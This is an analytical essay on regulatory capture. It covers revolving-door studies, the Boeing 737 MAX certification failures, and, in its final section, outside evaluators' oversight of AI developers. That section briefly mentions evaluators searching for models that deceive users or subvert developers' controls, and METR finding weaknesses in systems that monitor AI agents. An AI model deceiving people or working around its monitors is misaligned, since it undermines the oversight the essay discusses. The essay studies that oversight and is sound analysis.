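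Laffont and Tirole predict low-powered contracts where regulators are easy to bribe, and these contracts could also produce the link between corruption and overstaffing, even if nobody pays a bribe. A regulator who was harder to bribe would weaken the link in this case too. Researchers therefore can't tell from employment figures alone whether collusion happened or the government prevented it with low-powered contracts. They would need the companies' contracts as well.

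### Patent examiners and their future employers

Decisions by individual officials provide more direct evidence. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it should cover. Many examiners later join law firms that file patent applications. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Examiners have a lot of discretion because the supervisors who must approve their decisions have little time to check them.

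Tabakovic and Wollmann studied about a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015, of which 63% succeeded. Within each technical unit, the patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, so examiners could not simply pick strong applications from firms they liked. The study compared how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners who later left for a law firm had granted patents to that firm at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than to other firms.

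Examiners who later left to work for a firm were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Their grant rates were about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The bias towards future employers was larger when jobs were easier to find, averaging 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 in weak ones. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job influenced their decisions, since an examiner's liking for a particular firm should not depend on the state of the economy.

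Later patents cited the extra patents 21% to 27% less often, a common sign of lower quality, and examiners had done less to narrow their claims. Yet across all their work, the examiners who later left granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. A ban on later jobs might therefore remove the bias but also drive away good examiners.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their findings do not show an explicit agreement, because a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. An examiner may simply avoid annoying people she will soon ask for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz's model does not require an explicit deal either, but it does require the firm to reward leniency. The patent data show that examiners favour potential employers, but not that the law firms preferred lenient examiners to strict ones.

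### When future jobs go with tougher enforcement

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, seem to do the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; final version 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

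SEC lawyers who later left for any law firm won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but their results were otherwise no different. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range of specialisation in this work to the top quarter was associated with 28% higher damages, and with increases of about 7% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive. This fits Che's argument that a regulator who wants a later job has a reason to develop and display skill. On some measures, there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

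The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. In the theory, a captured supervisor hides evidence, which might prevent charges from ever being filed. The SEC does not name the companies it investigated but did not charge. As a partial and indirect check, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would find hard to drop. If lawyers normally did favours by dropping cases, to do a favour in these cases they would have to go easy on the defendant instead. The researchers found no sign of such leniency.

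Recent studies have not settled whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Miller and Curry (2026) linked the careers of US federal prosecutors to the outcomes of their cases and found that those who left for private practice had been more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. By contrast, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, suggest that senior regulators make themselves more valuable to future employers by actively regulating and enforcing the rules.

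These studies identify officials who eventually took industry jobs. Researchers can also look for officials who are trying to keep that option. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) summarises a study of 22 million federal employees over two decades. Restrictions on their later jobs apply only above a certain salary, and an unusually large number earned just below that threshold, apparently to preserve their options. Regulators in this group pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules. This method also captures officials who wanted an industry job but never got one. However, it still compares people who chose different careers, and those who care most about a future job may differ in other ways.

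The findings may conflict partly because employers learn different things from different kinds of decisions. An SEC lawyer who wins a large case demonstrates a skill that a defence firm can use for its clients, while a patent examiner who rejects a firm's application mostly costs that firm money. But prosecutions are also public and require skill, so this explanation does not easily account for Miller and Curry's result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects of the revolving door differ by agency. That describes the evidence fairly but does not predict the effects at an agency that has not been studied.

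Firms may also hire former officials for reasons unrelated to the officials' past decisions. Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. Firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio consider this consistent with firms paying for the regulator's knowledge. The government did not always benefit, because simpler contracts signed after such appointments were more likely to be renegotiated at extra cost. If the regulator's knowledge wins the contracts, the firm gains from the hire even if the regulator did it no favours while at the agency.

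### Same bank, different examiner

Supervisors may also be lenient because they lack staff or training, or because they want to protect local jobs. US banking provides an unusually good test because, since a 1994 law, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks. Each bank is examined and its health rated every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so a systematic difference in ratings must come from the examiners.

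*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of these downgrades. The gap was largest for the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that leaves most to judgement. The study is strong evidence that supervisors use their discretion differently even when they apply identical rules.

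Banks whose federal ratings had been much worse than their state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A typical increase in the gap raised that likelihood by 40%. The researchers accept that this does not prove that state leniency caused the trouble, but it suggests that federal examiners were not just being harsh and that state examiners had missed or ignored real problems.

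They tested three explanations for the leniency, which they called control, confusion and corruption. Control means that state regulators want to protect the local economy. A typical rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50%, the largest effect they found. Confusion means a lack of money and skill. States that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners were more lenient. Corruption includes the revolving door. States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient, and states whose examiners more often found jobs in finance were less lenient.

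This is weaker evidence against capture than it first appears. Agarwal and colleagues treat moves into finance as a sign that a state has skilled examiners, but these moves also reflect how often banks can offer examiners jobs. If skill makes examiners tougher and the hope of a job makes them softer, a state average shows only the net effect. The study did not match examiners with the banks that later hired them, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents. It also found state regulators about 30% more lenient towards larger banks, which fits all three explanations, because large banks pay higher fees to state regulators, employ more local people and are harder to understand. The largest banks may not have been in the data, since American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion.

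The effect of local unemployment raises a different problem for the theory, because state regulators who go easy on banks in a recession may be serving another principal, the state's politicians, rather than selling information to the bank. Deposit insurance is federal, so the state can get the local benefits of leniency while others bear much of the cost of a failure.

Before the 1994 law, state and federal supervisors generally oversaw these banks at the same time. After they began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved relative to similar banks outside the scheme. Alternation saved paperwork but let the lenient supervisor oversee a bank alone when its turn came. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, too, the two auditors check each other only when both are sent.

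### Fear of criticism

Even a regulator who wants no favours from a company may want it to keep quiet about the regulator's mistakes. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007, final version 2009) models regulators who want to make good decisions and also want to look competent to peers and future employers. Some are better than others at judging a company's costs. The company knows its true costs and threatens to publicise any mistake that hurts it, but says nothing about mistakes in its favour.

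An able regulator has little to fear from complaints. A less able one can hide her weakness by leaving prices alone, because nobody will complain if they are too high. She does not do this every time, because if only able regulators made tough decisions, a single tough decision would make her look able. Still, she is generous to the company too often, even though it gives her nothing.

Leaver tested this account with data on 99 electricity companies in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. When a company's costs fall, the state commission can open a review to cut its prices. Leaver expects commissioners with short terms to avoid such reviews because they will soon depend on what others think of them. Capture should have the opposite effect if, as Tirole argued, long relationships let regulators and firms build trust, so that longer terms lead to fewer reviews.

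The data favoured the explanation that regulators fear criticism. Lengthening terms from five to six years raised the estimated probability of a review by about 12 percentage points for companies with the most favourable cost trends, and had no effect for those with the least favourable. An extra year was also associated with savings of about $20 a year on a household's electricity bill. In five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The difference between these two falls is significant only at the 10% level. The records often don't show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, and a company would usually ask for one to *raise* its prices. Leaver used statistical controls to account for this.

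Leaver concludes that the data are inconsistent with capture, but they are inconsistent only with the kind that grows with time in office. A commissioner on a short term needs her next job sooner. If she hoped to find it in the industry, a short term would make her more lenient, which matches the data. George Hilton proposed this explanation in 1972, when he coined the phrase "minimal squawk". Leaver sets it aside because laws had largely closed off jobs in the regulated industry. The firm captures De Chiara and Schwarz's experts even though each serves for only a year.

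### Shared outlook

An official may also side with an industry without being paid to, because she sees the world as its members do. If she trained at the same schools and worked at the same firms, she may believe that a practice is harmless when an outsider would object to it. Rewarding her for evidence wouldn't help much if she doesn't recognise it when she sees it.

In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) say that research is inconclusive on whether departing SEC staff weaken enforcement, and they offer another account of how an industry might capture the agency. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they are concerned that the people who head the SEC's divisions may bring cultural biases with them. An article in ProMarket makes a similar point about the agency's enforcement lawyers. None of those its author identified as working there in 2015 had left to represent shareholders in traditional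 lawsuits against companies, and no middle or senior manager in January 2020 had come from that kind of practice. These figures describe the lawyers' career paths but don't measure how they decide cases.

Evidence on regulators' decisions is mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though their sample was small. They also cite studies from 1979 and 1986 in which US broadcasting regulators with industry experience were more favourable to the industry. Dal Bó's review pointed out that those regulators' political parties might explain the difference. Research described in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that regulators hired from industry favoured their former employers, but less so over time. One would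 expect this pattern from an old loyalty rather than from leniency in return for a future job, which should grow as the official prepares to leave.

### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Timing is one of several ways to distinguish these accounts:

| Reason for leniency | When it should be strongest | Who should benefit most | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later job | Before the official leaves, and when firms are hiring | Possible employers | A ban on such jobs |
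| Shared outlook | Soon after the official arrives from industry | Firms like her old one | Recruits from other backgrounds |
| Lack of resources | When cases are complex | Firms that are hard to examine | More training and experience |
| Fear of criticism | When a tough decision could prove wrong in public | Firms that can attract attention | Longer terms |

The patent study and a study of credit analysts by Cornaggia and colleagues, which deHaan and colleagues cite, fit the first row best. Analysts who left to join a company they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year before the move. But analysts who were only being polite to a future employer would show the same timing as analysts who were trading leniency for a job. To show a trade, researchers would also have to show that firms reward leniency. This would require records of everyone who applied for a job at a firm,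 including those it rejected, and of the decisions each applicant had made as an official. Pablo Spiller came closest in 1990, when he found that regulators who had served in more lenient periods were more likely to get industry jobs.

Researchers would also need to know what the official knew. A lenient report may come from an examiner who found nothing or from one who hid what she found. Files on investigations that an agency closed without charges would help, as would repeat inspections like those in Gujarat. If the second inspector finds violations that the first one measured and left out, lack of training is no longer a good explanation for the lenient report.

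Even these data would miss collusion that the legislature had prevented. To detect that, researchers would need to see how firms' contracts change when influencing officials becomes easier or harder, for example after a new ban on officials later working for the firms. The change in contracts could be hard to find. In the invented example, even making bribes far more wasteful lets an inefficient company keep only 2.5 cents more of each dollar it saves.

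## A case: the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Statistics on regulators' careers rarely show what an official knew when she made a decision, but investigators who can demand a company's files sometimes find out. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019, congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so the documents in it are stronger evidence than its conclusions. The documents show that some people working on the FAA's behalf had important information and did not pass it on,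 while others at the FAA never received it.

### Supervisors on the company's payroll

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of an aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. Regulators in other countries do the same. During the MAX's certification, the Boeing employees who did this work were called *authorized representatives*. They checked designs against the safety rules on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid and supervised them. There were about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 staff, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

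Under an older system, the FAA appointed these representatives individually, and each had a regular contact there. A programme created in 2005 let Boeing appoint and manage them. Its managers and advisers also handled most communication with the FAA, which did not want its specialists to deal with many separate enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and thought the new system lacked that check.

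The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. That month, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA in certification. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Like the auditors in Gujarat, these employees depended on the company they were checking, but the auditors could find other clients.

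### The software that changed

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. As a result, the nose tended to pitch up in certain sharp turns at high speed. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, a faulty sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly.

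Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without training in a flight simulator. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft, and Southwest had 200 on firm order. Boeing estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the 2021 settlement in which Boeing accepted a statement of facts.

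The first warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives learned of this test. No rule specifically required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

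In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. The description was technically correct, but the inspector general later found that it had led FAA engineers to pay little attention to MCAS.

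Two years later, Boeing told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need, that MCAS could operate only in those sharp, high-speed turns, which was true at the time. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at almost any speed, including the low speeds of take-off and landing. Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group did not know about the redesign, and it agreed.

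| Who | Task | Knew about the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's programme managers | Approve the design | Yes |
| FAA test pilots | Check how the aircraft handles | Yes, because it affected their test flights |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Supervise the delegated work | No |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decide how much training pilots need | No |
| Boeing's technical pilots | Keep the Aircraft Evaluation Group informed | Yes, at the latest from November 2016 |
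| Airline pilots | Fly the aircraft | No, and their manuals did not mention MCAS |

The chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed during a simulator session in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. By then, the Aircraft Evaluation Group had provisionally decided that pilots would not need simulator training. According to the Justice Department, neither man corrected the group's mistake. A week later, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's draft report on the aircraft, and in January 2017 he reminded the group to do so. The final report, published that July, did not mention MCAS.

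### Silence that cost Boeing nothing

The FAA was a supervisor for Congress and the public, but it was also a principal, with Boeing's authorized representatives as its own supervisors. All the conditions for a corrupt deal between Boeing and these representatives were present. The simulator test was hard evidence, the stake was large, and Boeing could reward or punish the representatives through ordinary salaries and promotions, which require no secret payment and lose little value in the transfer.

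If the test result would have led the FAA to require simulator training, Boeing would have had $243.6 million to protect. Any of the four representatives could have spoken up, so Boeing would have needed all four to stay silent and could have offered each about $61 million. In Laffont and Tirole's model, to rule out a deal, the FAA would have had to promise rewards of the same size, which no public agency could do.

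The committee's report contains no evidence that Boeing paid any of the four to keep quiet. Boeing had no need to, because the FAA offered nothing for such information and had no rule that specifically required representatives to report it, so they lost nothing by staying silent. Some raised problems inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them. A supervisor who had taken money to stay silent would be unlikely to put such questions in writing, but one who feared for her career might raise them only with colleagues.

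A faulty warning light fits the model more closely. It was supposed to alert pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing recognised the problem in August 2017, and an authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 without telling the FAA. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the light, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design. The representative had proof that Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match that design, but there is no evidence of a reward.

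The Aircraft Evaluation Group's case is different. It did not know about the redesign, so it had nothing to sell, and the FAA had not delegated the decision on training to Boeing. A reward for evidence or a ban on later jobs in the industry would not have helped unless it had led the group to investigate for itself. The usual remedies for such a failure are a duty to disclose, penalties for breaking it, and regulators who can run their own tests. (Overseers of AI systems face the same distinction, which a later section takes up.)

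The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign but did not tell the other offices. Nothing suggests that Boeing influenced them. In Laffont and Martimort's model, dividing information among regulators makes it cheaper to prevent their silence, but each regulator reports to a legislature that combines their information. At the FAA, nobody was in charge of the whole MAX certification, so Boeing could inform one office while another relied on an outdated description.

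Disputes over other parts of Boeing's aircraft come closer to the everyday meaning of capture. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a plan for the MAX's rudder cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could cut. A review panel also recommended against the plan, but senior managers overruled both the specialists and the panel. On the earlier 787, an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in steel. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against it. After battery fires in 2013, the FAA required the enclosure.

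These managers had heard the evidence and decided in the company's favour. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sees this as bias towards Boeing's business interests. But it documents nothing that the managers received in return, and managers who shared Boeing's outlook, or honestly judged the risk to be small, might have made the same decisions. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, many said that senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

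The FAA's reliance on Boeing's analyses also resembles soft capture, but an office with 42 staff may simply have been unable to do better.

### What remains disputed

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS and told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described the system to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information, some of which called MCAS new, but objects to how Boeing presented it. A review by several countries' aviation authorities found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not communicate with one another. This supports both sides, since Boeing disclosed the redesign, but not to the people deciding on training.

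It is also unclear how far up the company the deception went. Boeing said in a statement quoted by Inside Defense that the 2021 settlement was based on the conduct of two former employees. The Justice Department agreed that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The House committee puts more weight on pressure from above to avoid simulator training, but it could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the redesign with the request, made the same day, to remove MCAS from the manual. Boeing has admitted the deception, but in March 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the central figure in it, of fraud.

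The DOT Office of Inspector General's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), puts more of the blame on the rules. According to AVweb's summary, the FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but weak guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. If so, replacing the people involved would not have been enough to prevent that misunderstanding.

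### The 2020 law and what followed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which grew out of the House investigation.

| Provision | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them | The company withholds information |
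| The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature | The FAA relies on the company's analysis |
| The FAA must form a team for each new airliner that includes experts on pilot training | One FAA office knows what another needs to know |
| The FAA must approve each new representative, and the company may not stop representatives from contacting it | Representatives' knowledge does not reach the FAA |
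| Company supervisors who interfere with representatives' work face fines | The company can punish honest reports |

The first provision would have covered the redesign of MCAS. It might not have been enough on its own, because Boeing had already told the FAA's test pilots about the change. The second would have given the FAA a reason to ask how long Boeing's pilots took to respond.

The last two provisions make it easier for representatives to speak and riskier for Boeing to silence them. But they do not pay representatives for evidence, which Congress would do in Laffont and Tirole's model, and Boeing still pays their salaries. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough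 first.

In February 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021). The inspector general called on the FAA to focus on the greatest risks (AIN, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations (Shepardson, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*, 2021).

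Prosecution can make it unprofitable for a firm to withhold information from its regulator. Under the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved on simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught, so any deterrent had to come from the compensation and the other costs of the crashes. Without the crashes, the deception might never have come to light.

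In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme (*United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department reached another agreement, which let the company avoid prosecution. The department argued that this agreement held Boeing financially accountable and gave the families finality, but some relatives wanted a public trial, according to PBS News' *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*. Two senators had also urged the department not to let Boeing escape prosecution (OPB, 2025). The judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

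The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. These certificates concern how Boeing builds each aircraft, not its design. But alternating weeks lets the FAA test whether Boeing's representatives are lenient by comparing their findings with those of its own inspectors, as researchers did with state and federal bank examiners.

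## AI developers and the evaluators who depend on them

The FAA relied on Boeing for information, but it could refuse to certify an aircraft. Most outside organisations that check AI developers have no such power, and they see a company's unreleased models and internal records only if the company allows it. Here the developer is the agent, the evaluator or government body is the supervisor, and the public or its legislature is the principal. The supervisor looks for signs that a model is dangerous, such as deceiving its users or working around its developer's controls.

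### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", pointing to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

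OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people are to spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like".

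In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

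Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. A consultant that reports to the firm is not a supervisor in the theory's sense, even if its work is useful.

The new terms are still better than the old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's earlier contracts with assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything, and both the results from unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. A year later, Transluce has editorial control of its report and has published the conditions it works under.

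### Governments as supervisors

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

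Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from their providers, restrict the models' access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to examine it. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts tests done for research, so it is disputed how far these powers extend to work inside a company's laboratory.

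| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI | US voluntary framework | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the supervisor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The government | EU law |
| Who pays | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
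| Who controls access | Anthropic | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | The developer on paper, under pressure from export controls | The Commission, which can fine a refusal |
| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic may require redactions | OpenAI may ask for redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | The government | The Commission, under EU confidentiality rules |
| Can outsiders check the findings? | Only what remains after redaction | Only what remains after redaction, though anyone can repeat some tests on released models | Hardly, since the government has not released details of the framework | In part, since the company can challenge a decision in court |
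| Staff interests and later jobs | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | Federal ethics law restricts some later work but allows industry jobs | For two years officials must report new jobs, which the Commission can forbid |

The comparison with banking fails in the third row, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners but Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to METR. Gyges considers this difference decisive and argues that METR has no authority over the company that the company cannot revoke. But legal authority does not guarantee strict supervision. American state bank examiners had it and were still more lenient than federal examiners who applied the same rules.

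### What silence could be worth

A developer's stake in an evaluation depends on what happens after a damaging report. The developer might have to delay a model, pay for new safeguards or restrict what customers can do. If nobody acts on such reports, the developer loses little more than some reputation and has little reason to influence them. The stake is much higher when a government can keep the model off the market. A law that made release depend on an evaluator's approval would give the evaluator more power, but it would also give developers more reason to capture it.

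Money is probably the least important way a developer could reward leniency. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the result. A fee can still influence a report if the next contract depends on what the report says, which is why Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the plants. But Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

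An evaluator can find another donor, but only the company can give it access to the company's unreleased models. Suppose the evaluator values another year of access at 50, and expects a 90% chance of being invited back after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. Softening the report is then worth 15 to the evaluator, although the company has offered nothing and may not intend to punish a harsh report. Softening would be worth nothing if the evaluator had a fixed term or if somebody else decided on renewal.

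Transluce is in a similar position. It will write up its six-week pilot around early 2027, when it hopes to begin a fuller assessment with broader access. The two sides intend to go ahead with that assessment but have not settled the details.

Unlike a secret bribe, the access a company gives an evaluator may lose none of its value in the transfer, so a larger reward may be needed to keep the evaluator honest. The company grants access openly and may benefit from it, since evaluators find flaws that its own staff have missed. METR, for example, found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

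An evaluator that believes its presence makes AI safer may also feel little discomfort at keeping quiet. It can reason that toning down one finding will let it discover ten more next year, and it may be right. Developers may therefore find it easy to use access to influence organisations that care deeply about safety, even though such organisations are hard to bribe with money.

A company can use access to influence an evaluator only as far as the evaluator values that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator with access to four companies has less to lose if one withdraws it, unless a harsh report would also put off the others.

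Jobs and ownership are a third kind of reward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the price was far larger than any assessment fee, and other small evaluators now know that a developer may be willing to buy them. That prospect could support an unspoken promise of the kind De Chiara and Schwarz describe, though nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted Goodfire for its leniency. A cooling-off period for individual staff would not stop a developer from buying the whole organisation.

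Friendship can influence an evaluator even when no money changes hands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Shared backgrounds could make an evaluator lenient, but they could also make it stricter, since people in this community tend to take the risks of AI more seriously than most.

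### Findings without the evidence

Evaluators inside a company can obtain hard evidence, such as training records and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but for the theory it matters whether they can show that evidence to the principal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

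This may be a good reason, but evidence that was hard for METR became soft for the public, who have to take METR's word. Ajeya Cotra warns against such reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so safety standards cannot develop if they rest on judgements that other researchers cannot examine.

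METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Readers of such a notice at least know that something is missing, which they would not learn from a supervisor who reports finding nothing.

The notice reveals more when companies rarely redact harmless material. Suppose one report in five contains serious bad news and the company always cuts the evidence for it. If it also redacts 80% of the harmless reports to protect trade secrets, a redacted report contains bad news only 24% of the time. If it may redact only for narrow reasons, and cuts only 10% of the harmless reports, the figure rises to 71%. Tight rules on redaction therefore make the remaining redactions more suspicious, and more damaging to a company that has something to hide.

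According to the terms of Apollo Research's agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see the evidence, although the committee still belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

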